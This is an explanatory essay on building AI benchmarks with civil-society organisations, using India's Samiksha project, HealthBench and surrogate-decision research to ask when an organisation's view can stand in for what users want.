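# Building AI benchmarks with civil-society organisations: from interviews to rubrics

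## Benchmarks, rubrics and civil-society organisations

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks take their questions from exams or translate them from English. Some teams have begun instead to ask civil-society organisations (CSOs), such as health charities and legal-aid groups, what people want to know from a chatbot and what a good answer looks like. They then turn what they hear into test questions and scoring rules. A large example is Samiksha, an Indian project that ran a health pilot in 2025 and by 2026 covered four subjects in 11 languages.

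### Scoring advice that has no single right answer

Each test question in a benchmark is called a query. In this kind of work, the writer words it as a user would. One query from the Samiksha pilot is "I have low BP. Can I fast for Shivratri?" BP is blood pressure, and Shivratri is a Hindu festival that many people mark by fasting.

*Samiksha*, the report by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues on the expanded project, contrasts the project's queries with the style of MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its example of an exam question describes a 30-year-old man with sudden chest pain spreading to his left arm and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The exam setters know the right option in advance, so a program can mark the answer by comparing it with a key. The fasting question has no such key. Good advice depends on how low the person's blood pressure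 is, what medicines they take and whether their fast allows fruit, milk or even water, so two good answers could differ in almost every sentence.

Benchmark builders handle such queries with a rubric, a written set of criteria and a scale for scoring answers. The rubric in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the pilot, had four criteria. Raters judged whether the answer was clear and fluent, addressed the question helpfully, seemed accurate based on general knowledge, and gave enough detail without running on. For each criterion they chose Yes, Somewhat or No.

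Suppose a chatbot tells the person with low blood pressure to drink plenty of water and see a doctor before fasting. A rater might give that a Yes for clarity but only a Somewhat for helpfulness, since the advice about water is useless to someone whose fast forbids drinking. The rater can score the response this way without anyone first writing an ideal answer.

The pilot team decided against writing model answers for two reasons. First, a reliable reference answer in medicine takes an expert's time and careful checking, and the team could not hand that work to data workers, whom it paid by the task to write queries and rate answers. Second, the team reasoned that the queries reflect different lives and local conditions, so a single official answer would erase those differences and bring back the institutional bias that the project was meant to avoid.

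The argument from cost seems sound for any large set of health queries. The argument from variety is weaker for queries with a factual core. Another example from the pilot is the question of whether a woman can get pregnant from sex without a condom during her period. Answering "no" would be wrong whoever asked. Without a reference answer, the rater has to catch that error, and the pilot's data workers reported that accuracy was hard to judge even when the team asked only for their general impression.

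Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, finds benchmarks moving away from a single overall mark towards "analytic" rubrics, which give a separate mark for each criterion, and "atomic" ones, which break the criteria into small individual checks. Samiksha's rubrics are analytic, and raters apply the same criteria to every query. A team can instead write query–rubric pairs, where each query has its own criteria. For the fasting question, one criterion might be that the answer includes a question about whether the fast allows water. Pairs can be much more specific than a shared rubric, but somebody has to write new criteria for every query.

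Much of the scoring is now done by a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers using a rubric included in its instructions. To check the content of an answer in Samiksha, the judge receives the question, the answer and a list of four possible problems: irrelevant material, an incomplete answer, repetition or excess length, and missing detail. It marks each as true or false, or reports that it found none. Researchers use model judges because there are so many answers to score. When 17 models each answer 23,785 queries, they produce roughly 400,000 answers. Bhat and colleagues' human raters individually scored 31,898 samples, which is a large number for a study of this kind but less than a tenth of the total.

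### Who tests AI systems

Developers test their own models before release, and outsiders test them afterwards. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares the two, using 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. The researchers scored how much detail each source reported on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Scores ranged from 0, for no reporting, to 3, for enough detail to understand and interpret the result.

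Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party papers 2.64. The gap is real, but probably exaggerated by how the researchers chose their sources. They found third-party papers by searching for evaluations on each topic, so nearly every paper contained something relevant, whereas they counted a developer's release report even if it didn't mention the topic. The scale also measures how much a source discloses, so a poor evaluation can score well if it is described in detail.

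The study is more informative about what each side can know. Only developers can report authoritatively on where their training data came from, what a model cost, what infrastructure it used and who moderated its content. Yet just 8 percent of their reports covered data and moderation labour. The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models, one of whom said that companies often run an evaluation only when it helps to win users, has a direct bearing on business results or is a legal requirement.

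Third parties can test how a finished model treats different groups of people, but they evaluate models from the United States most, followed by Chinese ones. Many of these evaluators are researchers, and Reuel and colleagues warn that an evaluation without meaningful input from the affected communities may measure the researchers' assumptions. One interviewee, from a non-profit developer, wanted "mechanisms that allow nontechnical stakeholders to translate their experiences." Consulting CSOs could be one such mechanism.

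### What CSOs are and why benchmark builders consult them

A civil-society organisation is a non-governmental, non-commercial body that serves, represents or campaigns for a group of people. These organisations know quite different things.

Service organisations provide help such as antenatal care, legal aid or adult classes. Their staff meet people individually and hear the same worries repeatedly. Advocacy groups campaign to change laws, budgets or attitudes. They tend to know where institutions fail people, but may have little daily contact with the people concerned. Membership bodies, such as trade unions and patients' associations, answer to their members. A union can put a draft rubric to its members and report what they decided, which a charity with an appointed board cannot do in the same way. Many organisations combine these roles.

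Samiksha's pilot team tended to choose partners that do service work. It looked for organisations that knew health care and their region, were in close contact with communities and had some experience of chatbots. It thanks five by name: ARMMAN, Eka Care, iLab, KHPT and KhushiBaby. Eka Care is a digital-health company, so it fits the usual meaning of "civil society" only loosely.

The first reason to work with CSOs is their contact with people whom existing tests leave out. About 80 percent of people worldwide do not speak English as their primary language, according to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), which presents a benchmark on Indian languages and culture. OpenAI built that benchmark with domain experts, who can supply a great deal of knowledge about a language or a field. Hamna and colleagues say CSOs add experience of working directly with low-income, rural and other marginalised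 groups, whose circumstances seldom appear in mainstream datasets.

An example from law shows what that contact might contribute. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes a woman who writes to a chatbot in mixed Hindi and English. Her husband sometimes hits her. She does not want him in jail, and she asks how she can stay safe. The chatbot replies in English, cites the domestic-violence act of 2005 and tells her to complain to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate.

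The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in AI and one of Samiksha's partners, calls this reply technically correct and expects it would pass most benchmarks. It then offers two replies informed by local knowledge, both in the woman's mix of languages. One gives her the number of a confidential 24-hour women's helpline. The other explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her, and that this is separate from sending him to jail. The scenario is an illustration, and the post reports no test of the claim about benchmarks, but it shows what a rubric about legal accuracy alone would miss.

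CSOs also know which questions recur. Those in the pilot described queries from their work on high-risk pregnancy, tuberculosis and menstrual health, and could say how people phrase them. An outside team could guess the topics, but would be less likely to guess that women may find it easier to raise a sensitive subject with a chatbot than with their families. Several of the pilot's topics took this into account.

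Some organisations have seen their own chatbots fail. Four of the five organisations in the pilot ran a chatbot, as did seven of the 14 in the expansion, and two more were building one. One CSO told the pilot team that its chatbot never caught on because health workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web. A benchmark score would not have predicted this, because the chatbot's answers were not the problem.

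Research on images suggests the same. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes work with three communities to define criteria for judging AI-generated images of their cultural objects. Participants contributed knowledge that was difficult to capture with reference images or automated methods. The study covered only a small set of objects, and it drew on community members themselves, whereas organisations that work with a community are one step removed from it. The CSOs in the Samiksha pilot told the researchers that their own observations could not replace input from users.

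### Samiksha in outline

Samiksha takes its name from a Sanskrit word for analysis or review. Three organisations run it:

- Karya, an Indian company that offers paid digital work to rural and economically disadvantaged people, recruits the data workers and manages their tasks.
- The Collective Intelligence Project helped to design the study and to decide how communities and CSOs would take part.
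- Microsoft Research India, a laboratory of the software company, advises on method and carries out the automated scoring and much of the analysis.

Microsoft describes Samiksha as an expansion of Pariksha, an earlier collaboration with Karya. Pariksha gathered 90,000 human and 30,000 automated evaluations of 29 models in 10 Indian languages.

| | Health pilot | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June–August 2025 | Report in 2026 |
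| Subjects | Health | Health, law, finance, education |
| CSOs interviewed | 5 | 14 |
| Languages | Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam | 11, including Indian English |
| Queries in the scored set | 810 | 23,785 |
| Models tested | 3 | 17 |

The work has three phases. First, researchers interview a representative of each civil-society organisation (CSO) about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. These interviews are open conversations, which replaced the pilot's original plan to collect finished pairs of queries and answers. Data workers then write queries in their own languages on the themes the researchers drew from the interviews. Finally, AI models answer the queries, and data workers and model judges score the answers with a rubric based on the CSOs' advice.

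Every stage of the pilot was small. Fifteen data workers, five for each language, wrote the queries, and 23 people rated the answers, 12 of whom had also written queries. The team describes the pipeline as co-designed with CSOs and community members, though the CSOs contributed only a few hour-long conversations. The expansion has more than 500 queries for each combination of subject and language. The team also held workshops in health, education and finance, where 11 experts from six CSOs discussed a sample of the models' answers.

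Samiksha is only partly independent of model developers. Microsoft's researchers helped develop the rubric and analyse the results, and Microsoft's own Phi-4 is one of the 17 models evaluated. Karya's data workers and the CSOs have no such stake in the models. Developers fairly often evaluate their own models in this way. Reuel and colleagues found 20 post-release sources in which a developer reported results for its own models alongside those of others.

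Some of the project's published figures are inconsistent. Bhat and colleagues say the expansion included 14 CSOs, but their breakdown by subject (four in health, four in law, three in finance and two in education) adds up to 13. A month before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project said the benchmark had more than 25,000 queries in six subjects, but the later report lists 23,785 in four.

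## Why an organisation's view is not user data

The CSOs in Samiksha's health pilot warned Hamna and colleagues that their own experience was no substitute for input from users. A benchmark team has practical reasons to overlook that warning, since an hour with one charity costs far less than a survey of the people it serves, and the charity's staff have already sorted what they hear. Hamna and colleagues count this sorting as a benefit of working with CSOs, which "filter and frame user concerns" in ways a technical team can use. But the team cannot see which concerns the staff left out.

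A stand-in is a person, organisation or program whose answers researchers treat as if users had given them. Data workers and language models that play the part of users are stand-ins. An organisation is an especially persuasive stand-in because its staff may have spent years with the people concerned.

### Four kinds of testimony

An interview about what people ask and what makes an answer good can produce four kinds of statement. The table shows them for an imaginary charity that supports people with tuberculosis (TB). The statements are invented, but the question about coffee is one of the real chatbot queries that CSOs passed to the pilot team.

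| Kind of statement | Example | What it is evidence for | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of what people ask | "People ask whether they can drink coffee during treatment." | Which questions reach the charity, and in what words | Anyone with the charity's call records or chatbot logs |
| Professional judgement | "The answer must warn them not to stop the tablets when they feel better." | What a safe answer contains | Other clinicians and medical research |
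| Campaign position | "A chatbot should send people to government clinics." | What the charity wants to happen, and its reasons | The charity's board or members |
| Guess about preferences | "Patients want a short answer." | What the staff believe about patients | The patients |

Staff who take calls know first-hand what people ask, but their memory may favour recent or striking cases, so records are better evidence. Two of the pilot's CSOs shared actual queries from their chatbots, with the users' informed consent. Those queries are user data, though they come only from people who used those chatbots.

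A professional judgement does not depend on what users like. If most TB patients preferred a reply that let them stop their tablets early, a good rubric would still mark that reply down, so a survey of patients could not replace the clinician in this case.

The charity also has full authority over its campaign position, because it chose it. The position may rest on long experience and may be right, but it is evidence about patients only if the charity arrived at it by asking them.

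A charity can vouch for what its callers ask, what its clinicians consider safe and what it campaigns for, but it can only offer an opinion on what patients prefer. A nurse may guess their preferences well, but if she expects them to want a short answer and they say they wanted a longer one, she was wrong. If they disagreed with her advice about tablets, that would not show she was wrong.

In conversation, people mix these kinds of statement. "Our patients need simple language" might mean that callers often misunderstand the charity's leaflets, that a misunderstanding would be dangerous, or that the speaker thinks patients would like simpler wording. CSOs in the pilot also mixed them. They observed that users often leave details out of their first message, and recommended that a chatbot begin by asking for them. They also said that community health workers tended to prefer concise replies,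 while patients and caregivers preferred longer and more reassuring ones. That claim is about preferences, but it deserves more weight than a hunch because it drew on evaluations of chatbots.

An interviewer can usually find out which kind of statement they have by asking "How do you know?", but they need to ask during the interview. The pilot team took notes and made no audio recordings, so it could not later recover a distinction the note-taker had missed.

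### Why guesses about users go wrong

An organisation meets the people who come to it, and they may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 women in a district are pregnant and 200 contact a maternity charity. Some of the women want long, reassuring answers from a chatbot, and the rest want short ones.

| | Women | Prefer long answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the charity | 200 | 150 | 75% |
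| Never contact it | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Whole district | 1,000 | 390 | 39% |

Even staff who listened perfectly would report that three in four women want long answers. That is true of the women they met, but it is 36 percentage points too high for the district, where most women want short answers. Interviewing more of the charity's staff would not correct the error, because they all met the same 200 women.

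The size of the problem depends on the share of the population that the organisation meets (*c*), the share of those people who hold a given preference (*p*), and the share of everyone else who hold it (*q*). The share in the whole population is then *cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*. Staff can observe *p* and may be able to estimate *c*, but they cannot observe *q*. In the example, if *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the true share could be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. The charity's error is (1 − *c*)(*p* − *q*), which is zero if the women who stay away hold the preference at the same rate as the women who come.

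The people who use a health chatbot may differ from those an organisation sees. One CSO in the pilot said that such chatbots could give people sensitive information without stigma, and could help those who put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. People who avoid clinics out of shame or poverty are among those a chatbot could help most, but an organisation that works through clinics is unlikely to see them.

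Homeless services have the same difficulty. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, interviewed people in a US county about a program that uses government records to rank homeless people for housing. A medical outreach worker told them, "You should be worried about who's not in the waiting room." One man who had been homeless described going to hospital in severe pain and leaving after staff searched him three times, apparently expecting to find drugs.

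Staff also see people's problems through the service they provide. A county worker in the same study gave the example of someone who visits the emergency room every week and then stops because he has moved into a tent. On paper he seems to need less help, but the worker thought his health had probably got worse. Other problems are harder for staff to notice. One example query in the Samiksha pilot comes from a woman who cannot speak freely to her gynaecologist because the gynaecologist tells her mother everything, so she is very unlikely to ask the gynaecologist that question.

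An organisation's mission can shape what its staff notice. The World Bank tested something similar on its own employees for its *World Development Report 2015*. Staff saw identical figures, presented either as a trial of skin creams or as evidence on whether minimum-wage laws reduce poverty. They interpreted the minimum-wage version less accurately. Those who favoured more equal incomes did worse when the figures showed minimum wages raising poverty than when they showed the reverse. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri) also reports ideological bias in experiments with staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Neither study involved charities, but campaigners who listen to clients may also give more weight to the stories that fit their cause.

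Fear of blame may also influence what an organisation recommends. The pilot's CSOs wanted chatbots to avoid premature diagnoses, keep a non-prescriptive tone and direct people to nearby care when appropriate. This is reasonable medical advice, but a cautious organisation might also recommend it to protect itself, and an interviewer would find it hard to tell that motive from concern for users. A user who cannot afford a consultation may want a more definite answer.

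Finally, researchers can mistake one person's account for the views of many. Each CSO in the pilot nominated a single representative. Even if a charity serves 100,000 mothers, an interview with one employee gives only that employee's view, and the employee may not be the one who takes calls from the mothers. Hamna and colleagues continued interviewing until they reached "theoretical saturation", the point at which further interviews add little that is new. This is a sensible rule for deciding when a list of topics is long enough, but it doesn't check whether users would agree, because the interviewees may all share the same mistaken belief.

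### How accurately stand-ins predict other people's answers

The World Bank's survey also tested how well staff could predict the views of people in the bottom, middle and top thirds of the wealth distribution in Jakarta, Nairobi and Lima. The team invited 4,797 staff and received 1,850 replies, about half of them from offices outside the Washington headquarters. Staff predicted how people in each group would respond to various statements, and the team compared these predictions with the answers those people gave when surveyed.

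Forty-two percent of staff predicted that most poor people in Nairobi would agree with the statement that vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilisation. Only 11 percent of the poor people surveyed there agreed. These percentages measure different things, so the 31-point gap is not the amount by which staff overestimated agreement. Staff also expected poor people to feel more helpless and less in control of their future than wealthier people, but people in different wealth groups gave similar answers.

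Staff in country offices did no better than those at headquarters, and staff who worked directly on poverty did no better than their colleagues. The World Bank attributes this to a shared picture of poor people that direct exposure to poverty had not corrected. The comparison doesn't fully support that explanation, because someone can work in a country office, or on poverty policy, and rarely talk to a poor person. The survey did not test people with much closer contact, such as health workers who visit homes every day. Still, the result suggests that working on behalf of a group is not enough to understand its views. It also suggests that colleagues can share the same mistake, in which case agreement between several organisations would be weaker confirmation than it looks.

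Research on medical decisions tests stand-ins who are about as close as possible to the people they represent. When a patient in the United States can no longer decide about treatment, doctors usually turn to a relative or someone the patient named in advance. This surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

Researchers test surrogates by describing an imaginary illness to patients who can still answer. In one scenario, patients imagine being in a coma after a stroke, with recovery unlikely, and say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviews 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin on a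 yes-or-no question.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than relatives whom the law would appoint by default. Having already discussed the patient's wishes didn't help on the whole either, though individual studies differ. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In a 1997 study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. Conversation may therefore help sometimes, but not reliably. According to research cited in *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, its main effect is that surrogates less often say they don't know. A benchmark team should watch for the same effect in interviews, since long contact with users could make an organisation's staff more confident without making them more accurate.

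Even the percentage of correct predictions can overstate how well a stand-in knows a person's wishes. A study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a clot-dissolving drug. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5 percent of the time.

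The researchers therefore also calculated kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Surrogates also said "yes" for 195 patients. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would still agree about 95.1 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was −0.02 when the question was whether the patient would join a certain type of clinical trial.

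The same applies to advice about chatbots. A CSO that predicts users will want polite answers is almost certainly right, but the benchmark team could have guessed that without an interview. The team most needs help with questions on which users disagree, and a CSO's accuracy on easy questions is little evidence that it will be accurate on these.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compares how well patients' choices are predicted by surrogates, usually family members, and by a rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates 78.4 percent. The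 paper also cites several studies in which doctors did worse than surrogates. Doctors are probably the closer parallel to CSO staff, since both know the subject and see many people without being close to most of them.

These percentages give a reason to doubt that closeness and good intentions are enough to predict what people want, but they do not estimate how accurate CSOs are. A surrogate has to predict one person's choice, whereas a CSO describes a tendency in a group, which may be easier because individual differences average out. More than 90 percent of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned life-saving treatment, while many chatbot queries are about diet or appointments. Surrogates are also needed because the patient cannot answer, but most chatbot users can speak for themselves.

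Some surrogates mispredict the patient's choice because they consider what would be good for the patient rather than what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates gave more thought to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed said they would not use a program that predicts patients' wishes. They had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Surrogates become more accurate when researchers specifically tell them to predict what the patient would choose. Interviewers could similarly ask CSO staff first what would be good for users and then, separately, what users would say they wanted.

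Kuo and colleagues' study is closer to benchmark work because staff and the people they serve judged the same AI system. The housing system predicts how likely a person is to visit emergency rooms frequently, stay in a mental health hospital or go to jail if they remain homeless for another year, and gives them a score from 1 to 10. The researchers interviewed four county workers, five staff of non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. They used unfinished comic strips to explain each part of the design, from its purpose to its data. They asked participants what they would do, then revealed what the developers had chosen.

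The groups had a good deal in common. A formerly homeless man thought the program favoured people who cause problems for others over those who suffer quietly. A non-profit worker similarly said it seemed to measure costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people. A team that interviewed only staff would still have heard this criticism.

It might have got other things wrong. The program does not take race into account, and a non-profit worker asked how anyone could call it equitable if it ignored discrimination against Black people. But several homeless participants wanted the program to ignore race. One of them, who identified as African American, said that "everybody has their battles." Staff could also run a questionnaire when they distrusted the program's score. One participant with experience of homelessness said of the questionnaire, "I'm a really good test taker. That's how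 I got in." People who need housing have little reason to tell the staff who assess them that they are good at the test.

In interviews, homeless participants criticised the program's purpose, data and predictions in detail. County workers also told the researchers that many in the county doubted whether people without AI expertise could give useful feedback on the program, and one wrongly predicted that they would talk only about their experience of housing.

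The study shows that staff and clients can both add something important, and that a team could not know in advance which of the staff's views clients would share. It does not measure how often staff are right about their clients. It covers 21 people in one county, and the researchers recruited homeless participants through county workers and service providers, so people who avoid services were probably missing here too.

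### Who may speak for a group

Accuracy matters, but someone can have a right to speak for other people without being able to predict what those people think. A member of parliament, for example, does not lose her seat when she misjudges public opinion. Political theorists have tried to explain where this right comes from.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin distinguishes several meanings of "representation". A representative may have authority because people gave it to her and can hold her to account. She may resemble the people she represents, or she may act in their interests and respond to their wishes. A charity may serve its clients' interests well even though they never chose it and cannot remove its director.

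Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience, and that the people concerned may accept, reject or never hear about. A benchmark team therefore shares responsibility for how it presents an organisation's views. The CSOs in the Samiksha pilot declined to speak for users. If a team published their advice as "what communities want", the team would be making that claim, and the users would have had no chance to object.

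In her essay "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects how listeners take their words, and that a privileged speaker can further silence the people they mean to help. But she does not conclude that people should speak only for themselves, because keeping quiet may leave a harmful situation in place.

Alcoff's point is a good place to start the case for relying on organisations. Some users cannot safely be direct with a researcher. A call about chatbots could put a woman with a violent husband in danger if he overheard it. The county in Kuo and colleagues' study had previously used a housing questionnaire that asked applicants, among other things, whether they had exchanged sex for money. Officials worried that such questions made people relive painful experiences and that the answers were unreliable. A service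 provider added that people fleeing violence may give false details so that their abuser cannot find them. Asking users directly can therefore hurt them and still produce poor data. A shelter worker who has heard hundreds of these stories in confidence may know more than a survey could find out.

Groups also have interests that individual preferences do not capture. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot how to recover a deposit quickly. The fastest route may be a private settlement in which the tenant promises to keep quiet. That could suit each tenant who takes it, while allowing the landlord to keep withholding other tenants' deposits. A tenants' union would want the chatbot to mention the risk to other tenants, but a survey about which answer tenants found most helpful might never reveal that concern.

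Membership bodies can also argue that their members chose them. A team that bypasses an elected patients' association to survey individual patients may weaken the body those patients set up to speak for them. Choosing who speaks for them may matter to people even when it does not lead to better predictions. Shalowitz and colleagues raise a similar possibility about medical care, that patients may care more about who makes a decision than about the decision itself.

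In General Comment No. 7 (2018), the United Nations committee that monitors the treaty on disability rights distinguishes organisations *of* disabled people from organisations *for* them. Disabled people lead and govern the first kind and make up a clear majority of the members. The second kind provides services or campaigns on disabled people's behalf, and the committee warns that these organisations' institutional interests can conflict with the rights of the people they serve. The committee tells governments to give particular weight to organisations of disabled people. It also sees a role for parents' organisations, especially for children or people with intellectual disabilities, but expects these organisations to help disabled people express their own wishes.

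Many of the CSOs that benchmark teams consult are organisations *for* their users in this sense. Samiksha's pilot team chose its partners by criteria suited to finding sources of topics and medical judgement. None of these criteria requires an organisation to answer to the people it serves, so meeting them did not give the CSOs a mandate to speak for users.

These arguments justify giving organisations a large role, but an organisation's guess about users is still not user data. The argument from safety applies fully to people in danger and to those who cannot answer for themselves, but much less to someone who wants to know whether they can fast with low blood pressure. Careful methods can also reduce the risk of asking people directly. Kuo and colleagues met participants individually and built their comic strips around a fictional character, so that people could discuss homelessness without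 having to talk about themselves. Where asking would still be dangerous, a benchmark team can use the organisation's best guess, provided the published benchmark labels it as a guess.

The argument from collective interests supports campaign positions. The tenants' union is entitled to say that a good answer mentions other tenants, and the team can add that criterion to the rubric and attribute it to the union, without claiming that tenants asked for it.

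A mandate gives a membership body the right to take such a position on its members' behalf, including on what a rubric should reward. Its officers may still be wrong about which of two chatbot answers the members would find more useful. If the body asks its members to vote on the two answers, the result is user data, at least for those who vote.

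## Asking for query–rubric pairs or holding open interviews

A benchmark team can ask a CSO for written query–rubric pairs, or it can hold an open interview, which follows a flexible list of topics and lets the interviewee raise matters the interviewer did not foresee. The main difference is that staff who write pairs turn their own experience into scoring rules, whereas after an interview the researchers do this for them.

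To write a pair, a staff member picks a question that people often ask and words it as a user would. She then lists what a good answer should include or avoid, and gives each item points according to its importance. A colleague may check the result. The team receives text that it can put into the benchmark almost unchanged. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that twenty clinicians who wrote rubrics for judging clinical documentation spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each one that the project accepted.

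An interview takes about an hour and requires no writing from the CSO. One researcher leads the conversation while another takes notes or records it. The team then compares what the organisations said, groups related remarks and drafts the criteria. The CSO doesn't see how its advice was used unless the team sends it the draft.

Suppose a maternity charity knows that many pregnant women stop taking their iron tablets. It might write this query: "I am 5 months pregnant and the iron tablets make me vomit. My mother-in-law says to stop. Can I?" This query is invented, as are the rubric and interview passage that follow.

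| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises her to speak to a nurse or doctor before stopping | +8 |
| Suggests a way to reduce the sickness, such as taking the tablet after a meal | +5 |
| Mentions that a health worker may be able to offer a different tablet | +3 |
| Tells her to ignore her mother-in-law | −6 |

In an interview, the same member of staff might say:

> "They don't tell us they've stopped. They say yes, I take it every day, and then we find the whole strip under the mattress. It's the vomiting, but at home they also hear that the baby will get too big. If your chatbot tells her to continue, she'll say yes to the chatbot as well. She needs something to say to her mother-in-law."

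The team can use the pair immediately. To score an answer, the team adds up the points for every criterion it meets and divides by the 16 points available. An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 13 out of 16, or 81 percent. If it also tells the woman to ignore her mother-in-law, its score drops to 7 out of 16, or 44 percent.

The interview passage contains information that the pair lacks, though it has no points or finished criteria. Some women who need this advice may never ask the question, because they are hiding that they have stopped. The passage also gives a reason to reward an answer that helps with the conversation at home. Researchers might turn that remark into different criteria, such as explaining simply why iron matters or inviting the mother-in-law to the next check-up, and only the charity could tell them which it meant.

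### Collecting criteria in writing

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses the written method on a large scale. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's report *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine chatbots, reports that HealthBench has a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks the criteria one at a time.

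The criteria come from physicians. OpenAI generated some of the conversations artificially and got others by having people try to make models fail, so the conversations are not a record of what patients ask.

OpenAI asked 261 experts in India to write questions from their own fields for IndQA, its benchmark on Indian languages and culture. The experts included journalists, linguists, artists and a chess grandmaster. The benchmark has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, about nine per expert. Experts also wrote weighted criteria, an ideal answer and an English translation for each question. Other experts reviewed the material until they could approve it.

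OpenAI tried the questions on its own strongest models and kept only those that most of the models failed to answer acceptably. This makes sense for measuring progress, since a question that every model answers well does not show which model is better. It would suit a charity less well. If the charity submitted the ten questions its callers ask most often, the filter might remove most of them, and the benchmark would no longer show whether a new model still answered them correctly.

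Written criteria are also expensive. *LexRubric* (2026) describes a legal benchmark with 872 items, each of which passed through three legal experts in turn. The project paid each expert between $44.10 and $73.50 per item for work on a reference answer and a rubric, about $154,000 in total, or $177 per item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive and gives it as the reason researchers have begun to generate rubrics automatically. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, a language model produced rubrics for two cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician at $100 an hour. But a model-generated rubric is little help to a team that came to a CSO for knowledge the model lacks.

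The Collective Intelligence Project has built Weval, an online platform on which people without technical training can write tests, called "blueprints". According to the organisation's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, blueprints contain rubrics, prompt templates and procedures for checking that the test works. The platform combines results into leaderboards. The organisation compares its ambition to Wikipedia's.

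The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) gives several examples. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the Project worked with Factum and grassroots groups to test chatbots on practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic answers, often even when the prompt included local details. In India, SimPPL used Weval to test models on reproductive and maternal health in three languages, with questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed. A project on political bias in the United States began with about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives, whose discussions led to 400 prompts and 107 criteria.

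These examples show that groups outside AI companies can produce usable tests, but not that a small charity could do so alone. The Collective Intelligence Project took part in the Sri Lankan evaluation, and the American project needed a large organised discussion. A CSO can avoid the programming by using a platform, but its staff still have to think of the queries, write the criteria and decide how many points each criterion is worth.

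### What HealthBench's rubrics penalised in India

Other people can reuse a query–rubric pair for a chatbot that its writer never had in mind. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health organisation in Mumbai, runs Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health from women in an underserved community. Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025) tested it with HealthBench in *Beyond the Rubric*.

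The researchers found 637 relevant queries in the benchmark and used the 330 with a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 and declined the other 86, mostly because they concerned places outside its knowledge base or needed specialist knowledge, such as diagnostic codes. HealthBench's automated grader gave the answers consistently low scores, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly. Two of the researchers, both native Hindi speakers, then examined the answers to find out why, and they describe seven cases.

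| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the rubric rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Is breastfeeding in public legal? | No law in India forbids it; a shawl gives privacy | US legal protections and differences between countries |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and pomfret, well cooked | Lists of fish from the US market |
| What does it cost to have a contraceptive coil fitted? | Free in government hospitals; private fees vary | US insurance cover and a price in dollars |
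| What does IVF cost? | Indian prices in rupees, varying by city and clinic | Prices in dollars for several world regions |
| A woman feels depressed two weeks after giving birth and asks for medicines or home remedies | Herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to a doctor | Examples of antidepressants, such as sertraline |
| Is a period almost two weeks late normal? | Common causes, and a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" | Explicit advice to take a test if sexually active |
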